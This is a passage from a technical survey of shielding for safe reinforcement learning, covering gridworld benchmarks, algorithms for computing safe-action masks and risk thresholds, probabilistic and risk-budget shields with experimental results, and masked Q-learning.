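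Other versions fill the maze with coins, which multiplies the number of states. With only 20 coins, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of collected and uncollected coins for every position of the agent and the ghost. Coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the agent, so MASA provides a safety abstraction, a smaller model that keeps only what matters for safety, here the positions and directions of the agent and the ghost. A mask computed from this smaller model is still exact.

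*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a version in which Pacman's own moves can slip. It sets the acceptable probability of being caught during an episode at 0.05 in the ordinary maze and at 0.5 in the slippery one. An agent in the slippery maze could therefore meet the constraint and still be caught in half of its episodes.

### MiniGridSafe

Standard MiniGrid has no random moves or other characters, and researchers who wanted to compute a shield for it had to write a formal model separately. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduces MiniGridSafe, an extension that adds random moves, other characters and a formal model.

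Slippery tiles can push the agent into a neighbouring cell, with probabilities that the user sets. A tile can also be tilted, so that the agent tends to slide in one direction whatever it does. With sticky actions, the agent may repeat a move several times. A step towards lava two cells away is then unsafe, because a single repetition would carry the agent into it.

The user gives each additional character a list of tasks, such as going to a certain cell, moving at random for a number of steps or following the agent. One example grid has an adversary on a fixed patrol route. The other has a lava cliff and tilted tiles, on which the agent has a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt. Pranger and Könighofer train agents with and without a shield on both grids.

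The automatic export may be the most useful addition. A single command writes the grid as a model in PRISM, a language for describing systems that involve chance, and a verification tool can then compute the risk of every action. Because the program generates the model from the grid, the designer can't introduce a mismatch by copying the rules incorrectly.

The exported model is an MDP if the grid has no adversaries. Otherwise it is a stochastic game in which the adversaries choose their moves to cause as much harm as possible. A mask computed from this game protects the agent against the worst the adversaries could do, but it may forbid moves that would be safe against adversaries on a fixed patrol. The tool also has to list every state individually, which limits it to small grids.

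### Comparing the grids

| Grid | Size | Danger | Randomness | Labels supplied | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | 8×6 | Water | None | Distance to water; MASA adds "water" and "danger" | Using a warning signal to avoid every violation |
| Cliff Walking | 4×12 | Cliff | None, or slips on two moves in three | None | Falls during learning; safe actions on slippery ground |
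| Frozen Lake | 4×4 or 8×8 | Holes | Slippery by default | None | Limiting risk when the reward has no penalty |
| MiniGrid Lava Gap | 5×5 to 7×7 | Lava | No random moves | Lava visible as a tile type | Recognizing danger before touching it |
| Colour bomb | 9×9 or 15×15 | Bombs | 10% of moves fail | Bombs, goals and, in the larger grids, medic cells | Rules about history and recovery |
| Bridge Crossing | 20×20 | Lava | 4% of moves fail | Lava | Taking a detour to reduce risk |
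| Pacman | 7×10 or 15×19 | Ghost | Ghost moves at random 60% of the time | Contact with the ghost | Moving danger and large numbers of states |
| MiniGridSafe | Set by the user | Lava or adversaries | Slippery tiles, sticky actions | Unsafe states named in the exported model | The whole process from model to trained agent |

Cliff Walking without slips is good for finding programming errors, since any fall under a supposedly correct mask means something is wrong. The second bridge layout is better for testing a risk threshold, and the 15×15 colour-bomb grid for testing an automaton. For a method that learns the mask, the researcher should choose a grid with a transition table but hide the table from the learner. The researcher can then compare the learned mask with the oracle mask state by state.

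### Dangers that nobody has marked

In all of these grids, the designer has already decided what counts as unsafe. Suppose the island robot could also break by overheating in the sun. The labels, costs and distance readings would not register the damage, and a test that counted only water entries would show no violations. Hidden performance functions better represent this problem, because the agent cannot see the score that matters. But their designers already knew which mistake they were testing for, and Leike and colleagues acknowledge that each function is specific to its grid and may not carry over to other cases of the same problem.

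The standard grids also give the agent accurate information. For example, the island robot always receives the correct distance to the water. If its sensor sometimes read 2 when the true distance was 1, the simple distance mask would, at those times, allow every move beside the water, including the one that breaks the robot.

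## Computing the safe actions when the grid's rules are known

If the designer knows what every move can do, a program can compute the mask for the never-enter constraint before the agent starts. The program needs the list of unsafe states and, for each state and action, the list of possible next states. It doesn't need their probabilities, because the constraint rules out any chance of entering an unsafe state.

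### Deleting the dead ends

The program starts with W₀, the set of all states that are not unsafe, and sweeps through it repeatedly. Each sweep deletes every state that has no action whose possible outcomes all lie in the current set. If Post(s, a) is the set of states that action a can lead to from state s, then

W_{k+1} = { s ∈ W_k : Post(s, a) ⊆ W_k for some action a }.

The program stops when a sweep deletes no states, and W is the set of states that remain. For each state s in W, the mask allows action a exactly when Post(s, a) ⊆ W. The program never deletes the goal, because the episode ends there and the agent needs no further action.

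The example grid has 35 cells, six of them lava, so W₀ has 29 cells.

| Sweep | Cell deleted | Reason | Cells left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A5 | Every action leads to the lava at A6 | 28 |
| 2 | A4 | Every action leads to A5 | 27 |
| 3 | A3 | Every action leads to A4 | 26 |
| 4 | None | | 26 |

A2 stays in the set because the agent can still go south or west from it. The mask blocks the move east from A2 because it leads to A3, which the third sweep deleted.

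A rule that checks only the next cell uses W₀ in place of W, so it would allow the move onto the belt. Each further sweep extends the check by one move, and W_k contains the states from which the agent can be sure of avoiding lava for at least k more moves. A program searching ahead from A2 would have to search four moves deep to detect the danger, and deeper if the belt were longer. The sweeps don't need a preset depth because they continue until nothing changes.

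### Why the mask is safe and blocks no safe policy

An agent that starts in W and always takes an action the mask allows never violates the constraint. Whenever the agent is in W, the mask allows at least one action, because the last sweep did not delete the agent's state. Every possible outcome of an allowed action is also in W, so by induction the agent is in W at every step. W contains no unsafe states, because W₀ had none and the sweeps only remove states. The proof holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it covers an untrained agent that chooses at random.

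A second induction shows that the mask is no stricter than it has to be. In a state deleted by the first sweep, every action can lead to an unsafe state. In a state deleted by a later sweep, every action can lead to a state that is unsafe or already deleted. So from any deleted state, a violation is possible whatever the agent does. A masked action can lead to an unsafe or deleted state, so a policy that might take one has some chance of violating the constraint. The mask therefore changes only policies that could violate the constraint.

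Under the never-enter constraint, a list of actions can separate safe policies from unsafe ones, because no amount of risk is acceptable. Moldovan and Abbeel objected that such a list cannot always do this. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged.

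Neither proof shows that the agent will reach the goal. The mask allows it to push against the west wall at E1 forever. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield can sometimes help by keeping the agent out of states from which it could no longer reach its destination, such as when a drone has too little battery left. The agent must still find the way itself, for example by occasionally taking a random action.

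### Verified safe actions

When there are too many states to list, the program has to check actions in a way that takes less computation. The actions it can prove safe form the verified safe-action set. Krasowski and colleagues require that this set never include an unsafe action, though it may omit some safe ones.

In the example grid, the designer could choose a fallback plan of walking west to the wall and continuing to push against it. The program verifies a move if the agent could follow this plan from the next cell without touching lava, or if the move reaches the goal. This check rejects all 12 unsafe moves. It also rejects three safe ones, the move north from B7 to A7 and the two moves at A7 that bump into a wall. The fallback plan leads west from A7 into the lava at A6, so the agent could never collect a coin placed at A7, even though it could safely leave to the south.

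The first proof still works for a verified set, because after any verified move the next step of the fallback plan is also a verified move, so the agent always has a verified move to make. Krasowski and colleagues prove the general version, in which every verified action leads only to safe states that also have a verified action.

They make an exception for the last state of an episode, which only has to be safe itself. With three moves left, an agent at A2 could step east onto the belt, and the episode would end with the agent at A5, one cell short of the lava. A mask that used this exception would depend on the number of moves left, so the designer would have to add that number to the state.

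### The safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the same set by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. Each turn, the environment chooses what the agent observes, within the limits of the model, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment chooses. For the never-enter constraint, this region is W.

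When a rule depends on past steps, the game combines the rule's automaton with the model. The water tank with the three-second valve rule becomes a game with 602 states. When the tank holds about three litres, the shield blocks closing the valve, because the valve would have to stay closed for three seconds while up to one litre a second flows out. The tank might not run dry if less water is used, but the shield has to prevent the worst case.

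Both pre-shields and post-shields can use the winning region to test whether an action is safe. With a post-shield, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The version of the paper published in 2018 describes only the post-shield.

That version tests the shield with Q-learning on two grids, where a robot has to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall. On the 9×9 grid, only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded agent tended to learn faster. An unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never earned as much reward as the others.

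On the second grid, which is 15×9, the robot also has to avoid an opponent that circles the centre. The researchers tried ranked lists of one and three actions, with and without a penalty each time the shield corrected the agent. Only the agent with three ranked actions and no penalty found the best path. All the shielded agents were safe, but how the shield was connected to the learner affected how well they did the task.

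Alshiekh and colleagues also tested an 18×5 Pacman maze with one ghost. Computing the shield took less than seven seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode. In the two robot grids, the shield used an exact model of the environment, so those results show how much a correct model can help but not what happens when the model contains errors.

### Opponents and slippery floors

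To include an opponent, the designer adds the opponent's position to the state and counts every move it could make as a possible outcome. The algorithm then keeps a state only if the agent has an action that is safe against all of those moves.

Pranger and Könighofer tested such a mask on their grid with a patrolling adversary, allowing no risk. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily throughout training. In the earlier drone experiment, the unshielded agent did eventually learn to avoid collisions, so how much a shield helps after training depends on how hard the danger is to learn to avoid.

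The algorithm treats chance like an opponent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone flying near buildings in a southwest wind. In one cell beside a building, the wind can blow the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east, so the first sweep deletes that cell. Later sweeps delete cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three moves.

This can be far too cautious. Suppose any move on the floor of the example grid could slip in any direction, even if only once in a million moves. The first sweep would delete every floor cell next to lava, including the start. The next sweep would delete their neighbours, and after five sweeps only the goal would be left. The designer would have no usable mask and would need a probability limit instead.

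Random moves don't always have this effect. In the slippery version of Cliff Walking, the first sweep deletes no cells, because every cell has at least one action that cannot move the agent into the cliff.

### Safety abstractions

A safety abstraction leaves out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the coins in Pacman or the drone's destination. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the amount of computation needed to build a shield depends on the size of this smaller model and the rule, however complex the rest of the environment is.

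Their driving experiment uses a very coarse abstraction. The car moves in a 480×480-pixel area, and the learner receives its position and heading. The shield's only input is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. The program computed this shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

An abstraction has to be conservative, meaning that anything that can happen in the real environment can also happen in the model. Suppose the designer of the example grid merges C2 and D2 into one state to save space. Moving south is safe at C2 but leads into lava at D2. The merged state must include both outcomes, so the mask forbids moving south in either cell, and the agent loses a safe move at C2. If the designer had copied only the outcomes from C2, the mask would have allowed the agent to walk into the lava from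 D2.

The program also has to find the right abstract state while the agent is running. In Pranger and Könighofer's tool, the user normally writes a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If that function is wrong, the agent may receive the mask for a different state, even if the model is correct.

### The cost of large state spaces

Repeated sweeps are easy to program but can be slow, since a belt of 1,000 cells would need 1,000 sweeps to delete. A faster version works outwards from the unsafe states. It counts each state's actions that still look safe. When it deletes a state, it crosses off every action that could lead to it, and when a state's count reaches zero, it deletes that state too.

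In the example grid, A6 is lava, so the program removes the move west from A7, the move north from B6 and all four actions at A5. This leaves A5 with no actions, so the program deletes it and removes the moves that lead there, and so on back to A2. The program handles each possible transition at most once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the model.

Computing the safe actions is difficult because the model grows quickly as opponents and doors are added. With 25 floor cells, the agent and one opponent can occupy up to 25² = 625 combinations of positions, and a second opponent raises this to 15,625. Ten doors that can each be open or closed multiply the number of states by 1,024. Krasowski and colleagues consider the method of Alshiekh and colleagues practical only for small sets of discrete states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best current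 methods can handle billions of states, but adds that real applications may need far more.

### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the model including every transition that can happen. Suppose the designer of the example grid mistakes the conveyor for ordinary floor. The algorithm then deletes nothing, and the mask allows the agent to step east from A2. At A3 the agent may try to go back west, which the mask also allows, but the belt carries it to A4 and then into the lava. The agent obeyed the mask at every step, but the proof fails because it assumed that every real outcome of an allowed action was in W.

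Extra transitions in the model don't cause violations, but they can make the mask too strict. If the designer wrongly modeled every floor cell as slippery in all directions, the algorithm would delete the start and leave the agent with no safe moves. A designer who is unsure whether a transition is possible should include it, as long as the mask still leaves the agent enough actions to complete its task.

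Striking that balance can take a lot of work. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a driving-simulator shield whose model was cautious and matched reality most of the time. The model was good enough to enforce the safety rule in the experiments, but designers would have to adjust such a model for each new application. The work calls the reliance on a predefined model a fundamental limitation of shielding.

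A program can watch for errors by comparing each real move with the model's predictions. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also repairs the shield while the agent is running. The shield's designers write their assumptions about the environment as logical formulas. When the agent observes something that contradicts an assumption, the program changes the formulas and reports which ones it weakened and why.

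This kind of monitoring would come too late on the conveyor. The first sign of trouble is that the agent chooses west at A3 and ends up at A4, where it can no longer escape. The repaired mask would help only in later episodes. A fallback action, such as braking or landing a drone, would not help either, because no action stops the belt.

A designer who suspects an error in advance can instead give the program several possible models. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that remains safe as long as at least one model is correct at all times. In the example grid, the designer could supply one model with the belt and one without it, and allow only the moves that are safe in both. The agent would then stay off the belt without needing to know which model was right. The method can't protect the agent from a belt that is missing from all the models.

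## Setting the mask when moves can fail by chance

A never-enter mask treats a one-in-a-million chance of falling like a certain fall, so it may block nearly every move on a slippery grid, even when the agent could avoid all danger. Heck and colleagues tested such a mask in a 5×3 corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Some policies never fall into the pit, but the mask allowed only 2% of the actions that an agent chose for reward alone. To give the agent more freedom, a designer has to accept some risk and therefore measure the risk of each action.

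### The risk of an action

Let r(s) be the smallest probability of an eventual violation that any policy can achieve from state s. This number is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 at the goal, where the episode ends. Everywhere else, two formulas define it:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′)

r(s) = min risk(s, a)

The sum is over the possible next states, and the minimum is over the available actions. The risk of an action is therefore the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible.

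Suppose the example grid is icy along the edge of the lava. In cells D2 to D6, a move east or west has a 1% chance of sliding the agent south into the lava, and all other moves work as before. At D2, moving north has a risk of 0, because the agent can then stay away from the edge. Moving south has a risk of 1. Moving east leads to lava with probability 0.01 and to D3 with probability 0.99. From D3 the agent can leave to the north at no risk, so

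risk(D2, east) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01.

A program can compute these numbers by value iteration. It sets r to 1 in the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the two formulas to every state. On the conveyor, r becomes 1 at A5 in the first pass, at A4 in the second and at A3 in the third. The sweeps for the never-enter mask deleted these cells in the same order.

The starting values matter because the formulas can have several solutions. In a closed room without lava, every move leads to another cell of the room, so the formulas hold if every cell has a risk of 0 and also if every cell has a risk of 1. The true risks are the smallest solution, and value iteration approaches them from below. If the program stops early, it underestimates the risk, and the mask may allow moves it should block. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant called interval iteration,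 which also computes an upper bound, and they build their shield from that bound.

If slips can happen everywhere and the episode never ends, an accident is almost certain eventually, whatever the agent does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore often counts only violations within a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

### A threshold for each action

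The simplest probabilistic mask allows an action when its risk is at most δ, a safety threshold for one action. With δ = 0.01, the mask at D2 is (1, 1, 0, 1), and the agent can walk along the edge. With δ = 0.005, the mask is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the agent has to take the longer route along row C.

In some states, no action meets the threshold. If every move had a 10% chance of going in a wrong direction, even the safest action at E1 would have a risk of at least 3.6%, so a threshold of 1% would rule out all four moves. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer then allows whichever actions have the lowest risk, which at E1 is only north. This keeps the agent moving, but the threshold no longer limits risk in the most dangerous states. A mask with a threshold of 1% may still allow an action with a risk of 50% if every alternative is worse.

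Pranger and Könighofer tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on their grid with tilted, slippery tiles beside a lava cliff. With either threshold, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

Accepting a little risk can also improve learning. In an experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers a package among buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The researchers computed risks over 20 steps and tried thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0. The shield with a threshold of 0 forced the drone to fly around a building.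 The other two let it fly between the buildings, on a route slightly further from the walls than the one the unshielded agent learned.

### Comparing actions with the safest one

A single threshold may be too strict in one part of a grid and too loose in another. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, argue that when every available action carries some danger, a shield should judge actions relative to each other. An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), gives the exact rule. The shield allows action a in state s when

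δ · risk(s, a) ≤ r(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take any action with up to twice the smallest available risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.2, the shield allows actions with risks up to 0.4, and if the safest has a risk of 0.001, it blocks an action with a risk of 0.003. Setting δ to 1 leaves only the safest actions, and setting it to 0 blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so this shield needs no separate fallback.

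When a risk-free action exists, the rule has the awkward effect of blocking every risky one. On the icy edge, r(D2) is 0, and any multiple of 0 is 0, so the shield blocks every edge step for any δ above 0. Heck and colleagues found that the agent could avoid danger completely from the start in all their test environments, so the relative shield was as strict as the never-enter mask.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in Pac-Man mazes, where risk is often unavoidable. They estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in smaller mazes, then computed risks over the next ten steps. The table gives results from 300 training episodes in each maze.

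| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield helped in every maze, but with three or four ghosts it could not stop them from surrounding the agent. In a warehouse with several forklifts, Jansen and colleagues applied the shield only at the eight crossings nearest the exit, where collisions were most likely. The share of successful episodes rose from 16% to 71%. They also adapted the shield during a run, lowering δ to allow more actions when the agent stopped making progress and restoring it once progress resumed.

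In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) multiply the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose an untrained agent at D2 chooses each direction with probability 0.25. The adjusted agent goes north with probability 0.336, east or west with probability 0.332 each, and never south. This removes the certain fall to the south but leaves east and west, which each carry a 1% risk, almost as likely as north. Because the method has no cut-off, it makes the policy safer in each state without enforcing any particular limit.

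### How small risks add up

A 1% threshold per action does not limit the risk of an episode to 1%. On the icy edge, each step east has a risk of 0.01 because the calculation assumes the agent will leave to the north immediately afterwards, but the mask does not make it leave. If the agent takes another step along the edge instead, that step also has a risk of 0.01, so the mask allows it too.

The chance of surviving n edge steps is 0.99ⁿ. One crossing along row D includes five such steps, from D2 to D6, so it ends in lava with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. An agent that paced back and forth for 100 steps would fall in with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, without taking an action the mask forbids. Jansen and colleagues say that a series of bad choices can also make a violation likely under their relative shield.

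The designer could instead calculate each action's risk by assuming that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible afterwards. Any action that passed this test would be safe whatever the agent did next. But an agent at D1 could always walk to D2 and step south into the lava, so every action at D1 would have a risk of 1. Jansen and colleagues note that such a shield may leave the agent with no actions.

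Another option is to divide the episode's risk limit by the number of steps. If an episode lasts at most 100 steps and the agent can start without risk, a threshold of 0.0005 per action keeps the total risk below 0.05. But the mask then blocks every edge step, even though the agent could take five and stay within the limit.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers and rejects a shield that remembers earlier risks. Such shields tend to be cautious and hard to compute, and they forbid actions because of risks the agent has already survived. The sixth edge step is no more dangerous than the first, but a limit on the whole episode applies to the agent's plan before the episode starts. A plan to take 100 edge steps breaks a 5% limit even if the agent survives the first five.

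### Why no shield can be perfect

Remembering past risks is still not enough for a perfect shield. Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to every limit strictly between 0 and 1, and they prove it with a tiny environment. A chance event sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On either side, the agent can choose a safe exit or a move that certainly leads to a violation. The limit for the episode is 0.5.

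| Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Probability of violation | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Dangerous | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Dangerous | 0.5 | Yes |
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 1 | No |

The policy in the second row uses the dangerous move on the left, and the policy in the third row uses the one on the right. Both policies are safe, so a shield that leaves every safe policy unchanged must allow both moves. But it then also allows the policy in the last row, which always ends in a violation.

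The limit depends on what the agent would do on both sides, but the shield has information only about the side the agent has reached. A longer memory does not help, because the agent's history contains nothing about the other side.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and incremental shields

A shield therefore has to make some assumption about the paths the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken. For each choice so far, it adds

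(probability of reaching that point) × (risk of the choice − smallest available risk).

If the next choice would push the total above the limit minus the unavoidable risk at the start, the shield permits only the safest actions. On the icy edge, with a limit of 0.05, the total is 0.049 after five steps. A sixth step would raise the total to about 0.059, so the shield blocks that step.

In the left-right example, the optimistic shield fails. The dangerous move on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total, which is exactly the limit, so the shield allows it. It allows the dangerous move on the right for the same reason, and together the two moves exceed the limit. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it also allows some unsafe ones.

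The pessimistic shield blocks moves as if the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible elsewhere. On the left, it blocks the dangerous move because the dangerous move on the right would already account for a probability of 0.5. It likewise blocks the dangerous move on the right. The result is always safe, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments this shield was about as strict as the never-enter mask.

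A better compromise is to decide in advance where the agent may take risks. For example, a shield could allow the dangerous move on the left and forbid it on the right. This shield would be safe, but allowing any other policy as well would make it unsafe. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. An environment usually has many saturated shields, and choosing one means choosing which safe policies to give up.

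Their incremental method uses the agent's behaviour to make this choice. The program begins with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of choices the agent has proposed, each with the history that led to it, and calculates the highest probability of violation that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. If that probability is within the limit, the program adds the choice permanently. As the log grows, the shield approaches a saturated one. The order of the log matters, because allowing a useless risk early can leave too little room under the limit for a useful one later.

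The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it must wait until the end of each episode to update it. Suppose it updated the shield immediately in the left-right example. If the agent goes left by chance, it proposes the dangerous move there. The program calculates that adding this move to the shield keeps the worst case at 0.5, so it allows the move. The same happens if the agent goes right. The agent would therefore make the dangerous move in every case, although each updated shield is safe on its own. Updating between episodes prevents this because the shield is fixed before the agent goes left or right. However, it also means the program blocks each new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it.

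Heck and colleagues compared the shields in the corridor, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem in which a device serves requests on a limited battery. The next table shows their results for agents that sought only reward, with a limit of 0.2 per episode. The per-action shield in the table blocks an action if its risk exceeds the smallest available risk by more than a fixed amount. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

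| Environment | Violations without shield | Never-enter: allowed | Per-action: allowed | Per-action: violations | Built from a log: allowed | Built from a log: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 12.5% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 100% | 47.9% | 90.8% | 9.7% |
| Drone, 1,859 states | 24.0% | 20.7% | 100% | 24.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% |
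| Drone, 87,000 states | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 13.9% | 74.3% | 20.0% |

The per-action shield broke the limit in two of the four environments. In the power-management problem, it allowed every action even when the limit was 0.01, and the agent's violation rate was nearly 50 times the limit. But in the larger drone grid, it stayed within the limit of 0.2 and allowed more actions than the shield built from a log. A per-action threshold can work well, but the designer has to check the result because the method doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold over a whole episode.

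The shields that Heck and colleagues built during operation were slightly stricter than those built from logs, allowing between 54% and 94% of choices in the same four cases. Both kinds did poorly with an agent that moved at random. In the smaller drone grid, they allowed it hardly any more choices than the never-enter mask did, probably because each stored choice applies to only one history and a random agent seldom repeats a history. A version that ignored history allowed that agent 81% of choices there instead of 72%, but with the reward-seeking agent in the larger grid it was no better than the never-enter mask.

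The computing requirements were modest for grids of this size. The shields built during operation handled at least 700 decisions a second, compared with more than 2,000 for the never-enter mask, and none of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases, 40,000 steps of data brought the shield close to its final permissiveness.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead have the agent specify in advance how it will divide its risk. They add a number q to the state, much as the bomb rule added a counter. q is the agent's remaining risk budget, the largest probability of violation it may still incur. It starts at p, the safety threshold for the whole episode.

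At each step, the agent chooses an action and also a new budget q′(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q

q′(s′) ≥ r(s′) for every s′

The first condition requires the new budgets to average no more than the current one. The second requires each new budget to cover the risk that the agent can't avoid from that state. An unsafe state has r = 1, so its budget must always be 1.

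On the icy edge, an edge step uses 0.01 × 1 of the budget for the lava and leaves 0.99 × q′ for the next cell. The largest budget the agent can keep is therefore

q′ = (q − 0.01) / 0.99.

Starting from a budget of 0.05, the agent can take five edge steps:

| Edge step | Budget before | Budget after, if the agent survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0404 |
| 2 | 0.0404 | 0.0307 |
| 3 | 0.0307 | 0.0209 |
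| 4 | 0.0209 | 0.0110 |
| 5 | 0.0110 | 0.0010 |
| 6 | 0.0010 | Blocked |

This is just enough for one crossing along row D, as long as the agent doesn't turn back. A small amount remains after five steps because dividing by 0.99 raises what is left to account for the agent having survived. Plain subtraction would leave nothing. The remainder is too small to always allow a sixth step, but the agent can use it to take that step with a probability of about 0.1.

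Induction on n shows that, from a safe state with budget q, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most q. For n = 0, no violation has happened yet. If the bound holds for n steps, then the probability of a violation within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the new budgets, which the first condition keeps at or below q. The bound therefore holds for every n, however badly the agent chooses, so it also covers an untrained agent.

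### Dividing the budget between outcomes

In the left-right example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. Before chance decides the side, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, since these average 0.5, which allows the dangerous move only on the left. It can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each side and make the dangerous move half the time on either. It cannot assign 1 to both sides, because the average would be 1.

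Because of this freedom, the shield does not reduce the best possible return. Under the shield, the agent can follow any safe policy for the original grid by setting each new budget to that policy's actual probability of violation from the next state. These budgets always meet both conditions, so the best safe policy remains available. This holds if the program knows r exactly. If it has only an upper bound, the agent may lose some return, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the loss approaches zero as the bound approaches r, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

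The shield can also handle policies that choose actions at random. Suppose the budget on the icy edge is 0.03, less than the 0.049 needed to cross along row D. At D1, the agent can go east with probability 0.61 and north with probability 0.39, assigning a budget of 0.049 to D2 and zero to C1. It then takes the short route in about 61% of episodes and the safe route in the rest.

None of this contradicts Heck and colleagues' theorem, which concerns shields that are given only the agent's past and its next choice, and so have no information about what the agent would do if the move had the other outcome. Here the agent's choice includes that information, because the agent commits to a division of the budget between the outcomes before the move is made. However, the shield can't simply be placed around an existing policy, because the agent has to learn to set budgets as well as to move.

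### How the budget shield performed

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained their shielded agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. They compared it with PPO alone, PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for violations, and CPO. They tested on the two colour-bomb grids, the two bridge grids, Pacman and a media-streaming task in which the agent had to keep a data buffer from running empty without using its fast connection too often. The limits ranged from 0.001 to 0.05 per episode.

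The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing in every environment. In the colour-bomb and bridge grids, it also reached or nearly reached the maximum return of 1. It clearly outperformed PPO-Lagrangian and CPO everywhere. Those two algorithms seemed to learn the constraint but earned little reward under such strict limits.

The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO in most environments and much more slowly on the bridge grids. Plain PPO found its best route there almost at once because it could ignore the lava and go straight up, while the shielded agent first had to discover the detour. In this version of the second bridge layout, a failed move goes in one of the three other directions, so a single step beside the lava has a risk of about 0.013, more than the entire budget of 0.01. The shielded agent still needed no more than 100,000 steps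 in any environment.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues then raised the limit to 0.5 in case the strict limits had put the other algorithms at a disadvantage. CPO now found the best policy, roughly within the limit, in the smaller colour-bomb grid and the streaming task, but took much longer than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge in either. Neither algorithm converged within a million steps on the two bridge grids or the larger colour-bomb grid. These results are averages over only three runs.

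As in the earlier shield experiments, the shield had the advantage of a correct model, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to discover the danger through violations. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) is a later attempt by two of the researchers and a new co-author to remove the need for a model. It keeps the risk budget but replaces the computed risks with estimates learned from experience, and it limits expected cost instead of the probability of a violation. When a choice would exceed the budget, the shield mixes it with the action that has the lowest estimated cost, giving that action just enough probability to bring the average estimated cost back within the budget. In the experiments, the agent had far fewer cost violations, even early in training. However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the cost estimates, and the proof that the shield preserves the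 best return covers only environments where moves never fail.

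## Training an agent under a mask

A correct mask keeps the agent safe whatever it learns. But the learning algorithm also has to use the mask when it updates its estimates, or the agent may never learn to reach the goal.

### Masked Q-learning

Q-learning needs the mask in three places. When the agent explores, it picks at random among the allowed actions. When it uses what it has learned, it takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value. And when it updates an entry, it takes the maximum only over the actions allowed in the next state:

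Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), for a′ allowed in s′.

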